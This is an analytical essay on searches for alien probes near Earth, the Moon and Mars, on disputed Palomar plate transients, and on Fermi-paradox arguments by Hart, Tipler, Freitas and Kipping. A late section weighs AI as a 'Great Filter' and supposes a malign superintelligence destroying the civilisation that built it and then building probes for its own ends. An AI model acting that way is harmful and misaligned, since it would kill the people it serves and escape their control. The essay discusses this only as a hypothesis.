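In *A Search for Objects near the Earth-Moon Lagrangian Points* (1983), Valdes and Freitas report a much larger survey. They took 137 plates in 1981 and 1982 with a 61-centimetre wide-field telescope at Kitt Peak in Arizona. The plates covered two strips along the Moon's orbit, each five degrees wide. The strip around L4 was 48 degrees long, and the one around L5 was 55 or 60 (the paper gives both figures). The plates also covered areas of 25 by 13 degrees around L3, 15 by 24 around the Moon, and 14 by 14 around the Sun–Earth L2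 point, which is about four times as far away as the Moon.

Both men checked every plate independently and found no natural or artificial object. The detection limit at L3, L4 and L5 was magnitude 17 to 19, enough to show an object 1 to 3 metres in size if it reflected light as well as the Moon does. Moonlight reduced the limit to as poor as magnitude 10 on the plates nearest the Moon. At Sun–Earth L2, the limit was magnitude 14 to 16, enough to show an object about 20 to 40 metres in size. The 1985 paper gives magnitude 17 to 19 and a size of 4 to 10 metres for the same L2 plates, but the original report is more reliable.

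This search tested the region around L4 and L5, but only for objects moving at about the expected speed, because anything faster would have smeared across the plate and become too faint to see. An informal radar search there with the Arecibo telescope had also found nothing. The largest gap in the searches was Earth orbit. Clyde Tombaugh, who discovered Pluto, had taken 15,567 photographs in a five-year hunt for small natural satellites, but he concentrated on lower orbits than the ones that interested Freitas.

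### Was 99.9 per cent of the solar system unexamined?

Freitas claimed in 1983 that 99.95 per cent of all surfaces outside the Earth and at least 99.999 per cent of orbital space had not been searched for objects of 1 to 10 metres.

The first figure is nearly right. A sphere reaching to Pluto's orbit holds about 260,000 cubic astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The best telescopes could have seen a mirror-bright, ten-metre object up to one unit away. That range covers 4.2 cubic units, which leaves 99.998 per cent of the sphere out of range. The volume actually searched was smaller still, because a telescope has to be pointing at the object. Amateurs watched the whole sky to about magnitude 14, but they could have seen the same object only within a hundredth of a unit, which covers about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the sphere.

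But the total is a poor guide to what astronomers had missed, and the table above is a better one. Freitas had argued that a probe would be near the Earth, and his entire Earth-orbit region holds only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ cubic units. If he was right, the amount of unsearched space near Pluto hardly matters.

Freitas counted 50 million square kilometres of ground outside the Earth as examined, out of a total of 10¹¹. *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (Freitas, 1985) lists the examined areas as up to 10 per cent of the Earth, 1 per cent of the Moon, 0.1 per cent of Mars and almost none of Venus. A tenth of the Earth is 51 million square kilometres, while the shares of the Moon and Mars add up to about half a million. So nearly all the ground he counted seems to have been on the Earth.

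The total is also far too large, because about 1.2 × 10¹¹ square kilometres of it is the cloud tops of Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune, where nothing can land. Excluding the Earth, the solid planets, moons and larger asteroids have a combined surface area of only about 1.1 × 10⁹ square kilometres, calculated from their known sizes. Half a million square kilometres is 0.05 per cent of that, so the two mistakes cancel almost exactly and 99.95 per cent was indeed unexamined.

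### The Moon and Mars up close

Coverage of the Moon has improved greatly since then. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter photographs it at a resolution of about half a metre, and *Solar System Surface Technosignatures* (Henrique, Sheikh and Fields, 2026) counts more than two million images. It also counts over 92,000 close-up images of Mars, the best of which show 30 centimetres per pixel. According to Vidal and colleagues, images at about one metre cover only 1 per cent of Mars, and the global map has a resolution of 100 metres. If we count the whole Moon and 1 per cent of Mars, cameras have now photographed about 3.5 per cent of the solid ground outside the Earth at roughly the scale Freitas wanted.

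Henrique and colleagues say that nobody has yet used these images to set a numerical limit on surface artifacts. Such a search could work, since a computer program that looks for anything unusual, without first learning from examples, picked out the Apollo 17 lander along with fresh craters and volcanic pits. Small objects would still be hard to identify, because a ten-metre probe looks much like a ten-metre boulder from orbit. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu suggest also checking for odd temperatures or minerals. Freitas, however, did not expect a probe to be on the ground.

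Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu also tried to turn coverage into confidence. Suppose that the odds against an artifact in some region are Θ to 1 before a search, and that a search fine enough to see one covers a fraction f of the region and finds nothing. The probability that the region is empty is then

Θ/(Θ + 1 − f)

They assumed even odds (Θ = 1) that a probe was present. Searching half the Moon without finding anything raises the probability that it is empty from 50 to about 67 per cent, and searching a tenth of Mars raises it to 53 per cent. The probability hardly changes for the asteroid belt and the Lagrange points, where they estimated f, the fraction searched, at a thousandth or less.

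The formula is sound, but the result depends mostly on the even odds it starts from, which are arbitrary. If ten separate regions each had an even chance of holding an artifact, the chance that all ten were empty would be about one in a thousand before anyone looked. The calculation shows how little the searches have changed the odds, but it doesn't establish how likely a probe is.

### Asteroids and interstellar visitors

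Asteroid surveys have found a group of small bodies that share the Earth's orbit around the Sun. In *Looking for Lurkers* (2019), Benford proposed these as hiding places, because a probe on one would have raw materials, a firm anchor and cover. Some follow horseshoe-shaped paths relative to the Earth, approaching it from one side and then, many years later, from the other. Freitas thought a probe would not need raw materials and would avoid such orbits because they would take it too far from the Earth for too long. Benford noted that neither SETI researchers nor radar astronomers had examined these bodies. When *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* appeared in 2022, nobody had yet tried radar on them, although it could detect the nearer ones.

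The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, built to photograph the southern sky repeatedly, can reach roughly magnitude 24 in a single exposure. By the usual formula for asteroid brightness, it could detect a ten-metre limiting artifact out to about fifty times the Moon's distance, if the object were fully lit and moving slowly. Probes in Earth orbit would move much faster and leave long, faint streaks. Astronomers might catalogue even a clearly detected probe as a small asteroid. Vidal and colleagues suggest follow-up measurements of polarised light and spectra, which can reveal metal.

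IRAS, an infrared satellite launched in 1983, could in theory have detected artifacts of about 3 to 6 metres throughout the Earth–Moon regions, but its original software rejected asteroids and could have discarded evidence of artifacts with them. In *An Infrared Search in Our Solar System*, Papagiannis argued for searching the satellite's data, and he belonged to a group that was cataloguing the solar-system objects in them.

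Freitas expected little from searching for probes that only pass through the solar system. He calculated that the asteroid-search system of his day had about a 7 in 100,000 chance of spotting a shiny one with an area of ten square metres. Astronomers now find natural objects from other stars on such paths, including 1I/'Oumuamua in 2017 and the comet 3I/ATLAS in 2025. According to *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025), several observatories checked 'Oumuamua for signs of technology soon after its discovery. Some astronomers suggested that it was a light sail, but there are also natural explanations, and it left before anyone could collect enough data to determine what it was.

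### Flashes on old photographs

The most disputed evidence comes from photographs taken before the first artificial satellite. Freitas had said that the Palomar sky survey did not count as a search because its plates were only snapshots, but Villarroel, Marcy and colleagues (2021) used it as one in *Exploring nine simultaneously occurring transients on April 12th 1950*. They reported nine points of light close together on a single plate, all absent from plates taken half an hour earlier and six days later. One possible explanation is sunlight glinting off flat surfaces in a high orbit.

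Hambly and Blair, in *On the nature of apparent transient sources* (2024), found that the nine images are narrower and rounder than those of stars. They suggested that holes in the emulsion of an intermediate plate, used to make copies of the survey, produced at least some of them. Villarroel, Solano and Marcy, in *On the Image Profiles of Transients in the Palomar Sky Survey* (2025), replied that a flash lasting less than a second should look like that, because it ends before the air and the telescope's movements can blur it. The shape of the images therefore can't show whether they are flashes or flaws. The double exposure that Freitas and Valdes used to detect film flaws could not have shown this either, since a brief flash also leaves only one image.

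Villarroel's team then looked for patterns in thousands of similar points. They found fewer than expected inside the Earth's shadow, where an object in orbit would go dark but flaws in a plate should be as common as anywhere else. They also found that points were 1.45 times as likely to appear on dates within a day of a nuclear test. Watters and colleagues (2026) disputed both patterns and attributed the link with nuclear tests to the telescope's observing schedule. *A Response to paper Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures* (2026) replies that even among nights when the telescope was observing, those near a test have more points. *Independent Replication of Nuclear Test-Transient Correlations and Earth Shadow Deficit* (2026) reports both patterns again, but from the same survey, so any fault in the plates could affect both analyses.

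*Microscopy assessment of two multiple-transient candidates* (2026) examines the plates under a microscope to see whether this can tell a flash from a defect. It does not aim to settle what the points are, and for now they are weak evidence of anything in orbit. The shadow result also concerns objects at the height of today's communications satellites, inside the radiation belts that Freitas expected a probe to avoid.

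New observations could avoid the problem with old plates, because several telescopes can watch the same spot at once. In *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System*, Villarroel, Watters and colleagues (2025) recommend looking towards the Earth's shadow, where human satellites and debris cannot glint. The shadow narrows with distance, so a probe near the Moon's orbit could still glint in the same part of the sky.

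## Does the absence of visitors show that we are alone?

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, gave the Fermi paradox its original form:

1. If other intelligent beings had arisen in the Galaxy, they would in time have colonised all of it, including the Earth.
2. No beings from space are on the Earth now (Hart's "Fact A").
3. Therefore no other intelligent beings exist in the Galaxy.

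Hart spent most of the paper defending the first premise. He imagined colonists settling the hundred nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, and their colonies then doing the same. At a tenth of the speed of light, they would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if they paused between voyages. The Galaxy is about 10 billion years old. If others exist and haven't reached us yet, they must have set out in the last two million years, and Hart thought this too great a coincidence.

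Hart set a harder test for explanations that depend on what the aliens want. Such an explanation must cover every civilisation, not just 90 per cent of them, at every time after it becomes capable of space travel. If the inhabitants of a planet around Vega preferred contemplation to travel, that could explain why they stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but their descendants might feel differently a thousand years later, and so might the people of Procyon or Altair.

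Tipler replaced the colonists with machines, which changes the premises:

1. Any civilisation interested in interstellar communication will eventually build self-replicating probes.
2. Such probes would fill the Galaxy in at most 300 million years.
3. No such probes are in the solar system.
4. Therefore no such civilisation has arisen in the Galaxy, unless it did so very recently.

*More Recent Developments* quotes Tipler's reasons for the first premise. Once a probe arrives, its owners can use all the resources of another planetary system, and they can update the probe by radioing it new designs.

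The figure of 300 million years matches a speed of 100 kilometres a second, which Drake attributes to Tipler in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a 1982 collection of letters in Physics Today. Tipler's reply in the same collection gives 30 kilometres a second. At that speed, a probe would take a billion years to cross the Galaxy, still only a tenth of the Galaxy's age. Tipler put the cost of a probe at 3 to 30 billion dollars.

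Drake complained that Tipler treated whatever is possible as inevitable. Michael Gerver, a fusion researcher, made the same point, saying he could easily believe that the chance of a species spending $30 billion on a project that would take 10,000 years to produce results is below one in ten billion. In that case, every habitable planet in the Galaxy could have an intelligent species without any of them having launched a probe.

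### Would we notice a missing asteroid?

Freitas mainly objected to the observation itself. Hart's Fact A concerns beings who live on the Earth, so it would still be true if a silent machine were in a high orbit, but his conclusion would be wrong. Tipler needs the stronger claim that the whole solar system is empty. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), he calls the absence of extraterrestrials "an undeniable fact", but explains that they are "not obviously present" on our planet or in our solar system. Freitas could agree with that, since a probe a few metres across could be present without being obvious.

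Even if a probe factory had mined the asteroid belt, the missing material might not be noticeable. REPRO, Freitas's design for a self-replicating probe, has a mass of about 10¹⁰ kilograms, including fuel. Building one for each of the Galaxy's 10¹¹ stars would take about 10²¹ kilograms of material, roughly the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. Freitas asked how anyone could know that the belt had not once contained another Ceres.

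Nobody could know this from the belt's mass. Ellery (2022) writes in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* that the belt began with about as much material as the Earth and that Jupiter's early movements removed all but 0.1 per cent of it. That natural loss is about 6,000 times the mass of Ceres.

More probably, each planetary system would supply only one generation of probes. Ten copies of REPRO have a mass of 10¹¹ kilograms, as much as a rocky asteroid 400 metres wide. But 94 per cent of that mass is fuel from the atmosphere of a gas giant, so the solid parts of all ten would fit into an asteroid about 160 metres wide. The mass of the asteroid belt is therefore not evidence for or against such a visit.

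### Could exploitative civilisations destroy themselves?

Freitas conceded that the intact Sun and planets rule out exploitative civilisations in the solar system, and he concluded from the Galaxy's natural appearance that they are very rare or nonexistent elsewhere. In his popular version of the argument, he guessed that 99 per cent of possible types of civilisation are not exploitative, and observation had not excluded those.

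The other 1 per cent is a problem for him, because one exploitative civilisation is enough to consume a galaxy. If 10,000 civilisations have arisen and each had a 1 per cent chance of being exploitative, the probability that none was is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Freitas suggested that such civilisations destroy themselves before they can harm anyone else, with the distance between stars acting as a quarantine. He did not say what would destroy them, but noted that 99.9 per cent of species on Earth have gone extinct.

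Freitas's explanation is less demanding than the self-destruction that Hart had rejected, since only the exploitative civilisations have to die out. If there have been 100 of them, and 99.9 per cent die out before spreading, the chance that none spread is about 90 per cent. But Freitas also wrote that the Galaxy may contain millions of civilisations. One million would include 10,000 exploitative ones, and the chance that none spread falls to about 1 in 22,000. To explain the absence of visitors in such a crowded Galaxy, he needs a cause of extinction that almost never fails, and he has not named one.

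Extinction on Earth is a poor guide here, because many species spread widely before they died out. Ellery adds that self-replicating probes would keep operating after their makers were gone. Extinction would therefore explain the absence of visitors only if the makers destroyed themselves before launching any probes, or if the probes failed too.

### Sagan, Newman and the fear of runaway machines

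The astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman wrote the best-known reply to Tipler, *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983). According to Universe Today's *David Kipping has a new take on the existence of advanced life*, they questioned Tipler's rates of expansion and his assumption that colonies would last for millions of years. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, reports several other suggestions. Expansion might resemble diffusion, which is slower and less regular than a steady advance. Explorers might have deliberately passed over the solar system because intelligence was evolving here. Some civilisations might build machines to hunt the probes. Sagan and Newman also thought that a prudent civilisation would be afraid to build self-replicating machines.

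Tipler had already published an answer to the objection about speed. His probes could travel a thousand times slower than Hart's colonists and still have time to cross the Galaxy. Other writers have since defended his argument against the remaining objections. Kipping cites work by Duncan Forgan, who found that hunters would not greatly reduce the number of probes. Forgan also argued that a Galaxy-wide agreement to leave us alone would be hard to maintain because messages take so long to cross the Galaxy.

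Ellery thinks engineers could make self-replicating probes safe by using error-correcting codes to prevent mutations and a counter to stop the copying after a set number of generations. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), his editorial on the debate, compares the counter to the limit on how often an animal cell can divide, though it notes that cancers sometimes evade that limit. The counter need not stop the probes from filling the Galaxy. If each probe makes two copies per generation and keeps working, 24 generations produce 424 billion probes.

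This answer to Sagan and Newman also supports Freitas's argument. By Ellery's count, no probe would make more than 48 copies. Even if each copy weighed as much as REPRO, together they would use up an asteroid less than 700 metres wide. Safer machines therefore give us less reason to expect obvious signs of a visit. Ellery admits that nobody has mapped the solar system well enough to rule out undetected probes, but he still concludes from the lack of evidence that nobody sent any. He proposes searching asteroids for clays and other mining waste.

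### Is the paradox a logical fallacy?

In 1985, Freitas went further and claimed that the Fermi paradox is invalid as a matter of logic. Let A mean that extraterrestrials exist, B that they are here, and C that we observe them. He sets the argument out like this:

- A makes B probable.
- B makes C probable.
- C is false.
- So B is false, and A is false as well.

The argument uses the word "probable", which ordinary propositional logic cannot handle. If A makes B only probable, then A can be true and B false. Freitas also tried treating "probably C" as a single statement. The argument then needs the premise that C is not probable, but failing to observe something does not show that it was improbable.

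Freitas is right that the conclusion does not follow with certainty, but evidence can count against a claim without disproving it. If rain would probably have left the street wet, a dry street is a good reason to doubt that it rained. By Bayes' theorem, finding nothing lowers the probability that extraterrestrials exist whenever that result is less likely if they exist than if they do not.

Freitas anticipated this reply and objected that we have no statistics on extraterrestrials, so any probability we assign to their existence is a guess. This is a good reason to distrust the final number, but the evidence shifts the probability in the same direction whatever the first guess was, unless it was 0 or 1. Freitas himself reasons this way when he says that exploitative civilisations are rare or absent because we would otherwise see them.

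An example shows how much depends on the search. Let *p* be the initial probability that other civilisations exist, *s* the chance that they would have sent something here if they do, and *d* the chance that our searches would have found it. After a search finds nothing, the probability that they exist is

p(1 − sd)/(1 − psd)

With *p* at 0.5 and *s* at 0.9, the results are:

| Chance that searches would find it (*d*) | Probability that others exist, after finding nothing |
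|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.499998 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.09 |

The top row corresponds to Freitas's claim that 99.999 per cent of orbital space was unexplored, in which case the paradox has almost no force. That row understates the paradox's force if a probe would be near the Earth, where the searches have concentrated. A complete search that found nothing would make the paradox a strong argument, though still not a logically valid one.

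The value of *s*, the chance that existing civilisations would have sent something here, matters just as much. If *s* were only 0.1, even a perfect search that found nothing would leave the probability that they exist at 0.47. Freitas mocked the paradox by arguing that lemmings breed fast enough to cover the Earth within seven years, that none are in his back yard, and that lemmings therefore do not exist. The argument is absurd because we know that lemmings do not spread like that, so *s* is close to zero for them. Hart and Tipler, however, gave reasons for thinking that *s* is high for civilisations with starships.

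Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, agrees with Freitas that there is no paradox. He describes the argument that we are alone as a reductio ad absurdum, which assumes that extraterrestrials exist, infers that they should be here, and rejects the assumption because they are not. The inference requires interstellar travel to be feasible, the Galaxy to fill quickly, the Earth to be among the colonised worlds, and the colonies to last for many millions of years. Gray says that the argument cannot be valid because any of these might be false. Strictly, false premises would make it unsound, since validity concerns only whether the conclusion follows. Gray also objects to the argument's practical effect, as Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler when he ended funding for NASA's SETI programme in 1981.

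Ćirković (2016), in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, replied that many paradoxes in physics are not strict contradictions either. He thinks the Fermi paradox has grown more serious, because Earth-like planets in the Galaxy have a median age of about 6.4 billion years, nearly two billion years more than the Earth's age. Older planets give other civilisations more time to have reached us, which raises *s* but does not improve our searches.

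### Who would be here to see it?

The example assumes that someone would be here to search no matter what had happened. This is reasonable for a small probe, since humans could have evolved with one in orbit. But if machines had consumed the solar system a billion years ago, nobody would be here to notice. Any species that evolves on a planet must find that planet intact, however many others have been destroyed. Our intact system therefore rules out an exploitative civilisation here, as Freitas said, but it may be only weak evidence of how common such civilisations are elsewhere.

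Kipping works through this selection effect in a model of what he calls infections. An infection is any artificial process that spreads from galaxy to galaxy and leaves no room for observers like us. The fraction of the Universe filled by now is

f = 1 − e^(−kλ)

where λ is the rate at which infections start in each galaxy, and *k* depends on how fast they spread and how long they have had. If they spread at a tenth of the speed of light and could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one infection per million galaxies is enough to fill half the Universe. Ten times as many would fill 99.9 per cent.

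What our survival implies about λ depends on how we should reason from the fact that we exist, which is disputed. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. They all live in unfilled regions, so finding ourselves in one gives us almost no information about λ.

The self-indication assumption instead favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Kipping supposes that observers arise at a rate proportional to λ and survive only where no infection has arrived. Their number is then proportional to λe^(−kλ), which is greatest when kλ = 1. At that point, infections have filled about 63 per cent of the Universe, which would make exploitative expansion common. But the calculation assumes that wherever observers are more common, infections are too, and Kipping presents it only as a rough guide. He adds that nobody has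 a definitive theory of such reasoning.

### Machines that expand, and AI as an explanation

If the paradox is extended beyond the Galaxy, far more civilisations could have reached us. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued in 2013 that travel between galaxies is feasible. Ellery reports their estimate that probes moving at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.5 million galaxies in the last two billion years.

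Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, study "grabby" civilisations, which expand quickly, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy. They use these civilisations to explain why humans appeared so early, given that many stars will shine for trillions of years. Once grabby civilisations fill the Universe, no new species can evolve in empty surroundings, so any species that sees an empty sky must have evolved before then.

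Their model assumes that life must pass several very improbable evolutionary steps to reach our stage. Kipping notes that Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged this assumption in 2025, and his own model does not rely on it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) instead questions whether expansion has to be visible. It argues that machines could spread quietly even if no civilisations use the energy of whole galaxies, and that this makes searches for artifacts more important. This is close to Freitas's position and has the same difficulty, because it requires all the expanding machines to stay quiet.

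Others have proposed that AI stops civilisations before they can expand. They treat it as a possible "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's term for whatever stops most lifeless matter from producing an expanding civilisation. In his essay *The Great Filter*, Hanson warns that the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the worse our prospects probably are. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) assumes that civilisations develop AI and then superintelligence early in their technical history. Garrett infers that they transmit signals for only a short time, and compares this with the results of SETI surveys.

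If AIs destroy the civilisations that build them, that could explain a lack of radio signals, but it does not easily explain a lack of probes. Ellery lists extermination by a malign superintelligence among possible filters, and rejects them all as explanations for missing probes because a civilisation need survive only long enough to launch one. An AI that had destroyed its makers might also build probes for its own purposes. By Hart's test, AI can explain the absence of probes only if, every time, it destroys its makers before they launch any and then stays at home or fails as well.

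*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) suggests that we don't see machines colonising the Galaxy because machines never become conscious, and cites the lack of colonisation as evidence. This argument is weak, since a probe that follows instructions does not obviously need to be conscious. It also assumes that the machines are absent, which Freitas disputed.

By Kipping's figures, if most of the Universe is still unfilled, fewer than one star system in ten quadrillion can ever have started an infection. He told Universe Today that he finds it hard to imagine any future filter that strong, and he admitted that he has no good answer. But his limit applies only to expansion that leaves no room for observers. Probes that took one small asteroid from each system and left its planets alone could have crossed every galaxy in his model without violating the limit.
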